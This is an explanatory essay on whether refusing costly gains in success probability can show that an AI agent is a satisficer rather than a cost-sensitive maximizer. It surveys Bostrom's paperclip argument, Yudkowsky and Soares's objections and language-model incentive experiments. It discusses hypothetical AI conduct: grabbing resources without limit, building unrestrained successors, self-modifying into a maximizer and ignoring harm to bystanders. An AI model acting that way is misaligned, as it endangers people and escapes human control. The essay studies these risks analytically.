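# Why a finite cost-for-success tradeoff rate cannot by itself separate satisficers from cost-sensitive maximizers

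## The two kinds of agent and the inference in question

In decision theory, a maximizer is an agent that picks the best available option, and a satisficer is an agent that picks an option because it is good enough. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" from "satisfy" and "suffice" in the 1950s to describe how people and firms actually decide. Philosophers later used it in arguments about morality and rationality. It is now also used in the debate over the risks of advanced AI, where much of the worry concerns maximizers.

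That debate gives people a reason to find out which kind of agent an AI system is, but often they can observe only its behavior. Suppose an AI agent has a 95 percent chance of finishing its task. It could raise that to 98 percent at a large extra cost, but declines. Its refusal is weaker evidence than it seems that the agent considers 95 percent good enough. Explaining why requires a few definitions.

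### Success, cost and expected utility

The usual theory of maximizing is expected utility theory. The agent attaches a utility to each possible outcome, a number that expresses how strongly it prefers that outcome, and it has a probability for each outcome given each action. The expected utility of an action A is the sum of the utilities, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = P(O₁|A)·U(O₁) + P(O₂|A)·U(O₂) + …

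A maximizer takes the action for which this sum is highest. The formula doesn't specify what the agent cares about. In *Satisficing and Maximizing*, the philosopher Michael Byron imagines a racegoer whose best choice is not to bet if only money counts, but to place a bet once the utilities include the fun of betting. Costs likewise belong in the sum if the agent minds incurring them.

For an agent with a task, the sum becomes short. Let p be the probability of success, V the value the agent puts on success, and c the cost of the attempt. Cost can mean money, time, computation, or side effects such as damage to things near the work. Let λ be the weight the agent gives to each unit of cost. A cost-sensitive maximizer chooses the option with the highest value of

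V·p − λ·c

When λ is above zero, dividing V·p − λ·c by λ gives R·p − c, where R = V/λ, without changing how the agent ranks its options. R is the *stakes*, meaning the value of success in units of cost. An agent with R = $1,000 would pay up to $1,000 to turn certain failure into certain success. An agent with λ = 0 gives costs no weight, so it would accept any cost for any increase in p, however small.

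The probability of success p at a given level of spending c depends on the task. A convenient example is p = 1 − e^(−c/h), where h is the *difficulty*. Each additional h spent removes about 63 percent of the remaining chance of failure, so more spending always helps but never guarantees success. The figures below use h = $10.

| Total spent | Probability of success | Price per added percentage point in the last $10 |
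|---|---|---|
| $10 | 63.2% | $0.16 |
| $20 | 86.5% | $0.43 |
| $30 | 95.0% | $1.17 |
| $40 | 98.2% | $3.18 |
| $50 | 99.3% | $8.64 |

An agent's *tradeoff rate* is the largest cost it accepts per percentage point of added success probability. Suppose an agent at 95.0 percent can spend either another $10 or nothing, and the $10 would add about 3.14 percentage points. If it declines, its rate at that point is below $3.18. The rate is finite whenever the agent would refuse some price per percentage point.

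### Simon's satisficer

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon 1955) begins with what the theory of maximizing requires of an agent. The agent must put a value on every outcome, rank all outcomes on one scale, and, in the probabilistic version, know how likely each outcome is under each action. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or could, perform such computations in choices of any complexity. In chess, for example, looking eight moves ahead for each player means considering roughly 10²⁴ legal variations. When Simon worked through two middle-game positions looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than a hundred variations.

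So Simon replaced a fine scale of value with two categories, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The boundary between them is the agent's *aspiration level*, a term he took from psychology. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are then both satisfactory, though any sane seller would prefer $25,000. Simon's main answer to this objection was that offers tend to arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or reject each before he sees the next, so he takes the first acceptable one. If several arrive on the same day, he takes the highest.

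In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) described satisficing in terms of search. The agent has to find its options, and it begins with an aspiration level for how good an option it should find. It chooses the first option that meets this level and stops searching. With experience, the aspiration level rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce. Simon valued this procedure because an agent could carry it out with a reasonable amount of calculation and very incomplete information, even when it had no means of finding the best option.

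In the task above, a satisficer's aspiration level *a* is the success level at which it counts an option as good enough. A satisficer with *a* = 95 percent spends $30 and stops. It declines to spend another $10 because it has already reached *a*, and it doesn't need to work out what the extra percentage points would cost.

Some philosophers use "satisficer" for something stronger. Michael Slote has argued that an agent can rationally pass over an option it judges better, even when it knows that option is available. Byron's example is a man who prefers Zinfandel to Shiraz, owns a bottle of each, and opens the Shiraz because it is satisfactory. Many theorists find this baffling, since a preference at the moment of choice is supposed to reflect all his reasons. Simon's account does not require agents to choose options they judge worse. Here, "satisficer" means an agent that accepts an option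 because it reaches a set level of success, without seeking the best one.

### Why the difference matters for AI risk

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) gave the best-known argument that maximizing is dangerous even when the goal is small. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could use all the matter it can reach. Bostrom argues that a limit on the number does not remove the problem. Suppose the goal is to make at least one million paperclips, and the AI makes a million. Its senses and memory can err, so a sensible AI never puts the probability that it has failed at exactly zero. Making another batch lowers that probability a little further, and Bostrom writes that "There is nothing to be lost by continuing paperclip production."

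The natural fix is to ask for *exactly* one million paperclips, so that extra ones would count as failure. The AI then stops making paperclips, but it keeps recounting them and inspecting each one for defects. It can also build more and more computing hardware to think about how it might have gone wrong, including whether it hallucinated the whole production run. If utility is 1 for exactly a million good paperclips and 0 for anything else, then expected utility is the probability of success, so any recount that raises that probability at all is better than halting.

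People delivering a million paperclips count them once or twice and stop, because they have other things to do. When an agent has several aims, each recount takes away from its progress on the others, a loss economists call opportunity cost. Suppose success is worth $1 million to the agent and one more recount would raise the probability of success by one in a billion. The recount is then worth a tenth of a cent. If it uses a cent's worth of electricity that the agent could put toward something else it values, stopping has the highest expected utility.

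Bostrom's argument allows for this reply. He exempts AIs whose motivation is "of a special kind" and AIs whose final goal penalizes strategies with excessively wide effects on the world. In the notation above, the agent checks endlessly when λ is zero, or so close to zero that a tiny gain in the probability of success outweighs whatever resources the agent uses to get it. The reply therefore assumes a larger λ. Even so, it may not offer much reassurance. An agent might stop counting paperclips only to free resources for another project it pursues without limit. It is also restrained only by the costs it weighs. An AI that gives weight to its electricity bill but none to the people downwind of its power plant will economize on electricity, but it won't limit its pollution for their sake.

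A satisficer seems to offer a more direct solution, since an agent content with a 95 percent chance of success has no reason to pursue a slightly higher one. Bostrom also considered two versions of this idea and thought neither was safe. One puts the tolerance into the goal, such as making between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips. This changes little, because the AI still cannot be certain that its total is within the range, and if it maximizes the probability of that, it keeps checking. The other puts the tolerance into the procedure, so that the AI stops looking as soon as it finds a plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success. This is much closer to what Simon had in mind. Bostrom objects that nothing guarantees a modest plan. If the first plan the AI thinks of is the one that maximizes the probability of success, it meets the threshold, and the AI adopts it.

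Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, discuss satisficing in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Can we just make it lazy?* argues that a lazy person who could easily create a harder-working mind would hand over the work, and that a satisficing AI would likewise have no objection to building a successor that doesn't limit its effort. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* adds that planning has a simpler and more stable structure when it pushes on the world without limit than when it pushes a little and then stops. They present this as a lesson of past research, though a skeptic can dispute such a claim about which kinds of mind are easy to build. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* adds that an AI able to reach its goals without killing anyone might still not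 bother to avoid killing people.

The distinction still matters despite these objections. Bostrom's checking argument applies only to an agent for which any increase in the probability of success, however small, is worth having. If an AI agent really satisfices, the argument does not apply to it in that form, and critics have to rely on arguments about odd first plans or dangerous successors. Knowing that an agent satisfices is therefore useful, and people will be tempted to infer it from the agent's behavior.

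### The inference

In numbered steps, the tempting line of thought runs:

1. The agent refuses to pay a large cost for a small gain in its probability of success.
2. A maximizer would have paid.
3. Therefore the agent is a satisficer.
4. Therefore arguments from extreme optimization, such as Bostrom's, do not apply to it.

A search found no author who states all four steps, so this is a reconstruction. But several people have made claims close to parts of it.

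Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She questions the step from "AI systems will pursue goals" to "AI systems will try to control everything". She grants that the step is sound for many utility maximizers, but a system can push toward a goal without being one. She calls such systems pseudo-agents, and points out that any goal-directed system that physically exists, humans included, must be one, because exact utility maximization is computationally intractable. At the mild end, she imagines a machine made of a huge number of if-then reflexes that reliably tidies a house but never looks for strange new ways to do it. She also imagines an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable by making strategic plans and forecasting business conditions, but doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains.

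Grace reasons from how a system works to how it will behave. Her essay does not support the inference above, which goes from moderate behavior to the workings behind it. She later gives an example of a maximizer that behaves moderately. Someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources for better chess.

Something very like step 2 appears in the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, a page from a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book. "People satisfice, and so would an intelligent machine," one commenter wrote. Another doubted this, because an agent that has combined all its preferences may still have one best option, and it would then make sense to take it. A third sided with satisficing, arguing that a maximizing AI "would never stop optimizing and simulating" and that nobody would pay the electricity bill. That is an odd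 objection to maximizers, because a maximizer can count the electricity bill as a cost.

Some moral philosophers associate satisficing with the virtue of moderation. Byron illustrates the idea with a man in a cafeteria line who could take three pieces of chocolate cake but decides, on reflection, that one is enough. Byron reports David Schmidtz's objection that the opposite of moderate is immoderate, not maximizing. A satisficer with an immoderate standard may be content with nothing less than three dozen cookies. If time and other limits make further pursuit too costly, a maximizer can also end up with a moderate amount, so taking one piece of cake doesn't prove that the man is a satisficer.

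Economics has the same problem on a larger scale. People generally buy less of a good when its price rises, and textbooks derive this from consumers who maximize utility. In his lecture, Simon classed this pattern among "phenomena that fail to discriminate", arguing that it does not favor the textbook theory because many cruder decision rules produce it too. He could cite Gary Becker, a leading defender of maximizing models, who had shown that price changes alter what people can afford, and that this alone tends to produce the pattern whatever rule buyers follow.

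An agent's refusal to accept excessive costs does not show that it is a satisficer, because step 2 of the inference is false of maximizers in general. Any agent that chooses by V·p − λ·c with λ above zero will refuse once the cost is high enough. Step 2 is true only of a maximizer that gives costs no weight and, for practical purposes, of one whose stakes are enormous. Step 3 is also weak, because Grace's house-tidying machine neither maximizes nor satisfices, and Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares would all dispute step 4, but both steps depend on step 2. Measuring the agent's tradeoff rate precisely does not rescue the inference either, because a satisficer and a cost-sensitive maximizer can show the same rate.

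## Why one measured rate fits both agents

### The most a maximizer will pay

Suppose someone offers an agent an increase of Δp in its probability of success, at an extra cost of c. A cost-sensitive maximizer gains V·Δp by accepting and loses λ·c. It accepts if λ·c is at most V·Δp. Dividing both sides by λ gives the acceptance rule:

c ≤ R·Δp

An agent with R = $200 therefore pays at most $2 for one percentage point and at most $20 for ten. The starting probability makes no difference, so the agent values a rise from 10 to 11 percent as much as a rise from 98 to 99. It refuses the bargain from the earlier table, $10 for a rise from 95.0 to 98.2 percent, because it values those 3.14 points at only $6.28. It would need an R of about $318 to accept.

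Real AI agents face prices like these. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, models the expected profit from running an agent as the value of the task times the probability of success, minus the running cost and a term for the risk of incidents. In Su's experiment with two language models and 60 tasks, a policy for allocating computing resources raised the success rate on the hardest family of tasks from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. If the ordinary run costs one unit, the upgrade costs 3.8 more and adds 0.40 to the probability of success. By the acceptance rule, a maximizer buys the upgrade only if success is worth at least 9.5 units. A maximizer that values success at nine units will refuse it, and will seem to an onlooker to be content with 60 percent.

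An agent that maximized return on investment, Su's main yardstick, would refuse the upgrade and stay at 60 percent however valuable the task was. Return on investment is the value of the successes divided by their cost, so paying 4.8 times as much improves it only if the success rate rises more than 4.8-fold. That is impossible unless the rate starts below about 21 percent. The cost-sensitive maximizer defined above considers value minus cost, so it does respond to the value of the task.

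### The same purchase by two different rules

With $10 as the unit of cost, the difficulty h in the earlier example equals 1, and the curve becomes

p = 1 − e^(−c)

The curve has this shape when an agent buys many independent attempts at a task. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, studied how best to spend a fixed budget on competitive programming problems, starting from the fact that the failure probabilities of independent attempts multiply. Suppose each attempt costs $1 and fails 90.5 percent of the time. The probability that thirty attempts all fail is 0.905³⁰, or about 5 percent, so at least one succeeds about 95 percent of the time. The curve applies exactly only if the agent commits to all thirty attempts in advance, since it could otherwise save money by stopping at the first success. The attempts must also be independent. If the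 model lacks an idea that the problem requires, the thirtieth attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

Now take a maximizer with R = 20 units, or $200. It chooses c to make 20·(1 − e^(−c)) − c as large as possible. After it has spent c, a little more spending raises the probability of success by e^(−c) per unit, and the agent values that gain at 20·e^(−c). It keeps spending as long as this is more than 1, the cost of the unit itself. It stops when

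e^(−c) = 1/20, so c = ln 20 = 3.00 and p = 0.95

This leaves it with a net value of 16.0, compared with 15.3 if it had stopped at 2 units and 15.6 if it had gone on to 4.

The satisficer with an aspiration level of 95 percent also stops at 3.00 units, the $30 of the earlier example, without using R or λ. It increases its spending gradually, so the first sufficient option it finds is also the cheapest.

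An observer can infer an agent's tradeoff rate from the cost of additional success at the point where the agent stopped. At that point, c = 3.00, the curve rises by 0.05 per unit of cost, so one more percentage point of success costs 0.2 units, or $2. The agent bought all the success available below that rate and none that cost more. The observer therefore records the same rate, 0.2 units per percentage point, for either agent.

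For the maximizer, 0.2 reflects its preferences, since R/100 is the highest cost it will accept for another percentage point of success anywhere on the curve. For the satisficer, 0.2 is only the slope of the curve at 95 percent, so an observer who attributes that rate to the agent is really measuring the task. Below 95 percent, the satisficer would have accepted a cost higher than 0.2 for another point if it had to, and above 95 percent it accepts no further cost.

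### How general the match is

The same match holds at aspiration levels other than 95 percent. On this curve, a satisficer with aspiration level *a* stops where the slope is 1 − a, and a maximizer with R = 1/(1 − a) stops at the same point. Aspiration levels of 90, 99, and 99.9 percent match R = 10, 100, and 1,000, respectively. If the difficulty is h, the matching value is R = h/(1 − a). More generally, on any smooth curve where each unit of spending adds less success than the one before, the matching R is 1 divided by the slope where the satisficer stops.

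Without the condition about diminishing returns, there may be no value of R that reproduces a satisficer's choice. Suppose the only options are to spend nothing and fail, to spend 2 units for a 30 percent chance of success, or to spend 3 units for a 95 percent chance. A satisficer with *a* = 30 percent chooses the second. An agent needs an R of at least 6.7 before the 30 percent chance is worth 2 units, but any agent with an R above about 1.5 would rather spend the third unit to get 95 percent. A maximizer can still make the satisficer's choice, but only if its dislike of cost isn't proportional to the amount. If success is worth 20 to it, spending the third unit must lower its utility by at least 13, perhaps because the first two come out of its budget and it would have to borrow the third.

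Choice theorists have a broader result, which covers an agent's choices from many different sets of options. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) cites the economist Ariel Rubinstein for the point that satisficing over sets is indistinguishable from maximizing a preference, whatever the threshold. For example, a satisficer might always inspect options in the same order and take the first that is good enough. A maximizer could rank the good-enough options in that order and all the others below them. Whenever at least one option is good enough, both agents make the same choice, because the first good-enough option the satisficer finds is also the one the maximizer ranks highest.

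Such a maximizer would be odd, though, since it could prefer a 95 percent chance of success to a 99 percent chance at the same cost merely because it found the 95 percent option first. No agent that chooses by R·p − c would do that. The result therefore doesn't rule out testing, but a tester has to specify which maximizers count as rivals to the satisficer, because if any ranking is allowed, there may be no difference left to test.

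Philosophers have run into the same problem with people. *We Are Optimizers* discusses an example from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, who was on holiday on the Italian Riviera when she had the chance to go to Rome. She would have been happier in Rome, but she was content where she was and stayed. Greenspan took this to be rational satisficing. *We Are Optimizers* supposes that she has seven days left, and that a day on the Riviera is worth 10 units of utility and a day in Rome 12. The journey takes a day, and the hassle of moving subtracts 2 units. Staying is worth 70, and going is worth 6 × 12 − 2, which is also 70. Staying would be the best choice if the hassle were slightly greater, but going would be better if it were slightly less. The paper concludes that satisficing is a matter of "the decision logic not the option selected".

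Many economists would not be troubled by this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes Milton Friedman's influential view that a model may treat people *as if* they maximized, while ignoring what actually causes their behavior. That approach is enough to predict how much an agent will spend on this one task, since both models predict 3.00 units, but it doesn't show which rule the agent follows. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research, reports that the same is true of people, since observed outcomes alone can't establish that someone uses an aspiration level. It adds that the best strategy in a search problem often has the form of a satisficing rule, so the match extends to agents that meet their options one at a time.

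### What a finite rate rules out

A finite tradeoff rate still rules out an agent that gives cost no weight. One refusal is enough to do this, provided the agent understood the offer, had the means to accept it and believed that the gain was real.

A finite rate also rules out an agent that always takes the option with the higher probability of success and considers cost only to break ties. Decision theorists call these preferences lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

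Lexicographic preferences violate the continuity axiom, also called the Archimedean axiom, which is one of the conditions John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in 1944 to derive expected utility theory. When an agent ranks three outcomes from best to worst, the axiom requires some gamble between the best and the worst that the agent finds exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the best is success at no cost, the middle is success at a cost of 5 units, and the worst is failure at no cost. A maximizer with R = 20 values these at 20, 15 and 0, so it finds a gamble with a 75 percent chance of the best outcome exactly as good as the middle one. No gamble meets this condition for the lexicographic agent. It prefers certain success at a cost of 5 to any gamble with some chance of failure, even one in a trillion. If the chance of failure is zero, the gamble is certain success at no cost,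 which the agent prefers to the middle outcome.

So an agent with a finite rate is neither indifferent to cost nor lexicographic, but this excludes only the extremes. A refusal puts a ceiling on R, and the ceiling may be very high. An agent that won't pay $1 billion to raise its chance of success by one percentage point has a finite rate, but its R could be anything below $100 billion. Near the top of that range, it would pay almost $100 for an improvement of one in a billion. If recounts cost a cent each, Bostrom's paperclip maker could have a rate that high and still recount many times before another recount was no longer worth the price.

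### When extra cost stops hurting

A cost-sensitive maximizer's costs are guaranteed to be bounded only if its dislike of cost keeps growing until it exceeds the value of whatever the agent stands to gain. The acceptance rule relies on the stronger assumption that this dislike grows in proportion to the cost. Under that assumption, the agent never accepts a cost above R·Δp, which is at most R because Δp can't exceed 1.

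Disvalue can fail to do this even though it always increases. Consider a company with $15 million in assets and limited liability. Its first losses hurt its owners in full, but once the assets are gone, further losses fall on its creditors. An agent with a smoother version of the same attitude might assign a cost of c the disvalue

D(c) = 15·(1 − e^(−c/15))

For small costs, D(c) is almost equal to c. As c grows, D(c) keeps rising but never reaches 15. If success is again worth 20, we can compare the highest cost this agent will accept with the highest cost the ordinary maximizer will accept, when both start with no costs incurred.

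| Gain in probability of success | Value of the gain | Highest price, disvalue proportional to cost | Highest price, disvalue levels off at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 25 points | 5 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 50 points | 10 | 10 | 16.5 |
| 70 points | 14 | 14 | 40.6 |
| 80 points | 16 | 16 | No limit |

For the second agent, an 80-point gain is worth 16 and no cost can be worse than 15, so it accepts the gain at any cost, even a million units. Yet on one-point offers it has the same finite rate as the ordinary maximizer, 0.2 units per point. A tester who made only small offers would find it moderate and could not foresee how it would respond to a large gain. To learn whether an agent's disutility of cost is bounded, the tester has to offer large gains at very high costs.

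The rule also doesn't limit costs that the agent ignores, such as the pollution in the earlier power-plant example. In Su's profit formula, the risk of incidents rises with the square of the agent's authority to act on the outside world. If a designer leaves that term out, a maximizer of the remaining formula will take any extra authority that raises its chance of success enough to cover the other costs, however many incidents follow. Its tradeoff rate in dollars could stay the same, because a measured rate reflects only the cost that the tester varied.

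### A large payment does not prove maximizing

Suppose instead that the agent accepts a terrible bargain, spending 50 units to raise its chance of success from 94 to 95 percent. If it is a cost-sensitive maximizer, its R is at least 5,000, and it looks like the sort of agent Bostrom worried about.

But a satisficer with an aspiration level of 95 percent might also spend the 50 units. At 94 percent it hasn't reached that level, and if only this option reaches it, this is also the lowest-cost sufficient option. The satisficer's rule sets no limit on cost. The maximizer with R = 20, which behaved identically to this satisficer in the running example, would spend no more than 0.2 units on the same percentage point.

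Simon's satisficer can lower its aspiration level when satisfactory options are hard to find. In the basic version that Artinger and colleagues describe, it does so after searching for a fixed period without success. This may spare it some bad bargains, but the adjustment depends on how long the search has failed, so the agent still takes the 50-unit option if it turns up early.

In Su's experiment, an agent's decision about the upgrade doesn't establish whether it is a maximizer or a satisficer. An agent that accepts could be a maximizer with an R of 9.5 or more, or a satisficer with an aspiration level above 60 percent. An agent that refuses could be a maximizer with a lower R, or a satisficer for which 60 percent is enough.

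### Is satisficing just maximizing "p − c"?

Some people would say this is expected, because satisficing is maximizing with the costs included. A commenter made this claim on LessWrong in response to Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to modify itself could easily meet its target by becoming a maximizer. The commenter objected to his use of "satisficer" and wrote that a maximizer might have the utility function "p", the number of paperclips, while a satisficer would have "p-c", where c is the cost of the optimization process. Such a satisficer stops when marginal reward equals marginal cost.

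That is the stopping condition of the maximizer with R = 20, with probability of success in place of paperclips. Another participant objected that satisficers would then be a subset of maximizers. The answer was that this holds "for some definitions of maximizers", but that agents which weigh marginal gain against marginal cost do not generally seek as much of a thing as possible. That is true, and it is a good reason to distinguish cost-sensitive maximizers from agents that ignore cost, but not to call them satisficers.

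Other commenters rejected the related claim that satisficers are maximizers whose utility function has an upper bound. One pointed out that a satisficer's choice depends on the order in which it meets its options, whereas a maximizer, bounded or not, looks for the best action regardless of order. In a separate exchange about bounded utility, Armstrong reasonably called the disagreement "a linguistic debate", since he and the other commenter agreed on how each kind of agent would behave.

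The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the economist Kenneth Arrow for the view that agents with limited abilities are utility maximizers once all their constraints are clear. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) sets out the standard objection. An agent that explicitly tried to find the best decision, given the cost of deciding, would face a harder problem than an agent with no limits. Deciding how much effort to put into that problem would be another problem, and so on without end.

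The regress objection is strong against the idea that agents calculate the ideal amount of calculation, but much weaker against the acceptance rule. An agent offered a stated gain at a stated cost only needs to multiply R by Δp and compare the result with c. The regress therefore gives no reason to think that an AI agent that turns down such an offer must be satisficing.

Which agents we call satisficers also affects the argument about risk. Satisficing seemed reassuring because the agent stops at a set level of success, even when more would cost little. An agent that maximizes R·p − c has no such level, and it will raise its chance of success from 95 to 99 percent if the stakes are high enough or the task is easy enough. If we call every agent that subtracts its costs a satisficer, we include an agent with an R of a trillion dollars, which would pay up to $1,000 to reduce its chance of failure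 by one in a billion.

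## Vary the stakes and the difficulty

The maximizer and the satisficer in the running example both spend 3.00 units and stop at a 95 percent chance of success, but for different reasons. A tester can therefore try to tell them apart by changing the value or cost of success and measuring again.

### What each agent keeps constant

On the curve p = 1 − e^(−c/h), an agent that has already spent c gains e^(−c/h)/h in probability of success for each further unit of cost. A maximizer keeps spending until that gain falls to 1/R. Setting the two equal gives

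c = h·ln(R/h) and p = 1 − h/R

as long as R is greater than h. If it isn't, even the first unit costs more than it is worth, and the maximizer spends nothing.

A satisficer spends until 1 − e^(−c/h) reaches *a*, which gives

c = h·ln(1/(1 − a)) and p = a

The satisficer's formula does not include the stakes R, so changing R alone does not affect its behavior. When the difficulty changes, a maximizer adjusts its success level to keep the marginal rate at 1/R, while a satisficer maintains its success level even though the marginal rate changes.

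Suppose the tester doubles the stakes from 20 to 40, for example by making success worth $400 instead of $200. The maximizer raises its spending from 3.00 to 3.69 units and its chance of success from 95 to 97.5 percent. The satisficer still spends 3.00 units and stops at 95 percent.

By the usual statistical standards, a tester would need about 900 runs at each level of stakes to reliably detect a change of 2.5 percentage points in the success rate. The change in spending is easier to detect, since spending rises by 23 percent. Lowering the stakes also helps, because it moves the success rate further. At R = 5, the maximizer spends only 1.61 units and accepts an 80 percent chance of success.

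### The satisficer can be the less moderate agent

The tester can also leave the stakes at 20 and raise the difficulty, either by charging more for each attempt or by making each attempt less likely to work.

| Difficulty h | Maximizer spends | Maximizer's success level | Satisficer spends | Satisficer's success level | Satisficer's price for its last percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 95% | 3.00 | 95% | 0.2 |
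| 2 | 4.61 | 90% | 5.99 | 95% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 6.93 | 75% | 14.98 | 95% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.93 | 50% | 29.96 | 95% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 59.91 | 95% | 4.0 |

The maximizer spends more on harder tasks until the difficulty h reaches about 7.4 (R/2.718). Beyond that it spends less, and at h = 20 it does not attempt the task. The satisficer's spending grows in proportion to the difficulty. At h = 10 it spends 29.96 units, about 50% more than the most the maximizer would spend to turn certain failure into certain success.

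This matters for anyone who finds satisficers reassuring. If the costs are harmful side effects, the satisficer does more than four times as much damage as the maximizer at h = 10. On easy tasks, the maximizer does more damage. At h = 0.1, it incurs 0.53 units of cost to reach 99.5 percent, while the satisficer stops at 95 percent with 0.30 units.

The tester has to change the stakes and the difficulty separately, because the maximizer's success level depends only on the ratio h/R. If both double, the maximizer stays at 95 percent and spends 5.99 units, just as the satisficer does. In ordinary work, harder jobs often pay more, so records of an agent's past jobs could show a steady success rate even if the agent were a maximizer.

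### Stated payoffs: Malenfant's game

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game that gives language models a simple version of this test. Two agents each have a list of options with visible values, and one option on each list is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one it is. To do so, that agent must incur a query cost and give up an easy question of its own worth 0.35 points. It can then post an anonymous warning before both agents make their final choices. The team succeeds if each agent picks its best safe option. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard, where an agent bears the full cost of an effort that others cannot see but receives only part of the benefit.

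In the main test of incentives, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script, so that querying guaranteed team success and not querying guaranteed failure. Team success was worth 1 point in total, and the agent received a share α of it. Whatever it chose, the agent also received 0.15 points for its own final choice. Answering the easy question therefore paid 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50, and querying at a cost of k paid 0.15 + α − k. The two are equal when

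α = 0.35 + k

This is the earlier acceptance rule, c ≤ R·Δp, with stakes of α, a cost of 0.35 + k and a gain in probability of 1. An agent that maximizes its own payoff should query when its share, α, is above 0.35 + k and not when it is below.

Malenfant tested 67 combinations of query cost and share, using nine costs from 0 to 0.40. Each model faced each combination 45 times, for 3,015 decisions per model. For each cost, Malenfant estimated the share at which the model queried half the time and compared that share with the predicted boundary.

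| Model | Average boundary error | Queries when querying pays 0.05 less | Queries when payoffs are equal | Queries when querying pays 0.05 more | Queries in all cases where querying pays less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | No boundary | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
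| Fable 5 | No boundary | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra followed the rule almost perfectly. At a query cost of 0.40, for example, the predicted boundary is 0.75, and they switched at 0.738 and 0.775, respectively. These small errors mostly reflect how the models broke ties. The shares varied in steps of 0.05, and interpolating between steps puts the estimated boundary slightly low for a model that usually queries when the payoffs are equal and slightly high for one that rarely does. A satisficer that insisted on team success would have queried in every combination, so neither model behaved like one.

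Claude Opus 4.8 also switched close to the boundary, but it queried in nearly half of the cases where querying had the lower payoff. It did so more often at larger losses than at a loss of only 0.05, which makes no sense for an agent that cares only about its own payoff. In some of its written reasons, it acknowledged the loss and wrote that it wanted to keep the other agent from making an unsafe choice.

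Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 queried at least 50 percent of the time at every combination, so Malenfant could not estimate a boundary for them. Fable 5's choices fit a satisficer that pursues team success whatever the cost, but they also fit a cost-sensitive maximizer that counts its partner's benefit as its own. For such a maximizer, team success is worth the full 1 point, and the total cost of querying never exceeded 0.75. To tell the two apart, a tester would have to raise the total cost above 1.

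The close fit for the other models is also weaker evidence of maximizing than it looks, because the prompt stated the payoffs and asked for a short payoff check. In a typical explanation, GPT-5.6 Sol compared 0.5000 with 0.4500 and chose the larger number. This shows that a model can follow an explicit payoff rule, and that both stakes and costs then affect its choices, but not that it would find and weigh costs the prompt didn't list.

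The team was also certain either to succeed or to fail, so a satisficer had no intermediate success level to aim at. Because the easy question always led to a payoff of 0.50, an agent could have produced the same boundary by treating 0.50 as good enough and querying whenever the payoff from querying was at least that high. A tester could address this by varying the payoff of the easy question too.

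Malenfant also let the models play the whole game without a scripted partner. GPT-5.6 Sol queried 98.9 percent of the time at a cost of 0.15 and 4.4 percent at a cost of 0.40. When Malenfant held the cost at 0.10 and raised the weight on team success from 0.20 to 0.50, Sol's query rate rose from 0 to 100 percent. Fable 5, which had barely reacted to cost before, queried 55.6 percent of the time at no cost and 5.6 percent at a cost of 0.15. A model that seems indifferent to cost in one setting can evidently be very sensitive to it in another.

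Muse Spark 1.1's query rate also fell as the cost rose, from 76.7 to 3.3 percent. But the share of its responses in a valid format fell too, from 72.2 to 3.3 percent, so its apparent sensitivity to cost was at least partly a failure to follow the game's rules.

### Coins with no use

Prices can also have no effect on a model's choices. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let three Claude models explore four virtual rooms of letters to test whether a model's preferences could serve as a measure of its welfare. The experiment also varied prices tenfold. One room contained letters on topics the model had earlier said it liked. The others contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

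In some sessions the rooms were free. In others, each model received 200 coins and had to pay 20 to enter its favorite room, 10 for coding problems or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In a third set, each model earned 2 coins for entering its favorite room and 20 for criticism. Each model had ten sessions of each kind.

| Model | Letters read from favorite room, no coins | When it cost the most | When it paid the least |
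|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Claude Opus 4 read 4.6 of its favorite letters per session when they were free and 6.0 when they cost coins. This fits a model that maintains a level of favorite reading whatever the price, but it also fits a maximizer. The experimenters gave the coins no purpose, as Tagliabue and Dung point out, and a maximizer with no use for coins has no reason to save them. Coins were not scarce either. In every session with a recorded final balance, Claude Opus 4 still had at least 128 of its 200 coins. The models also paid to enter a room, not to read each letter, so a model that stayed for all 20 letters in its favorite room would have paid one coin per letter.

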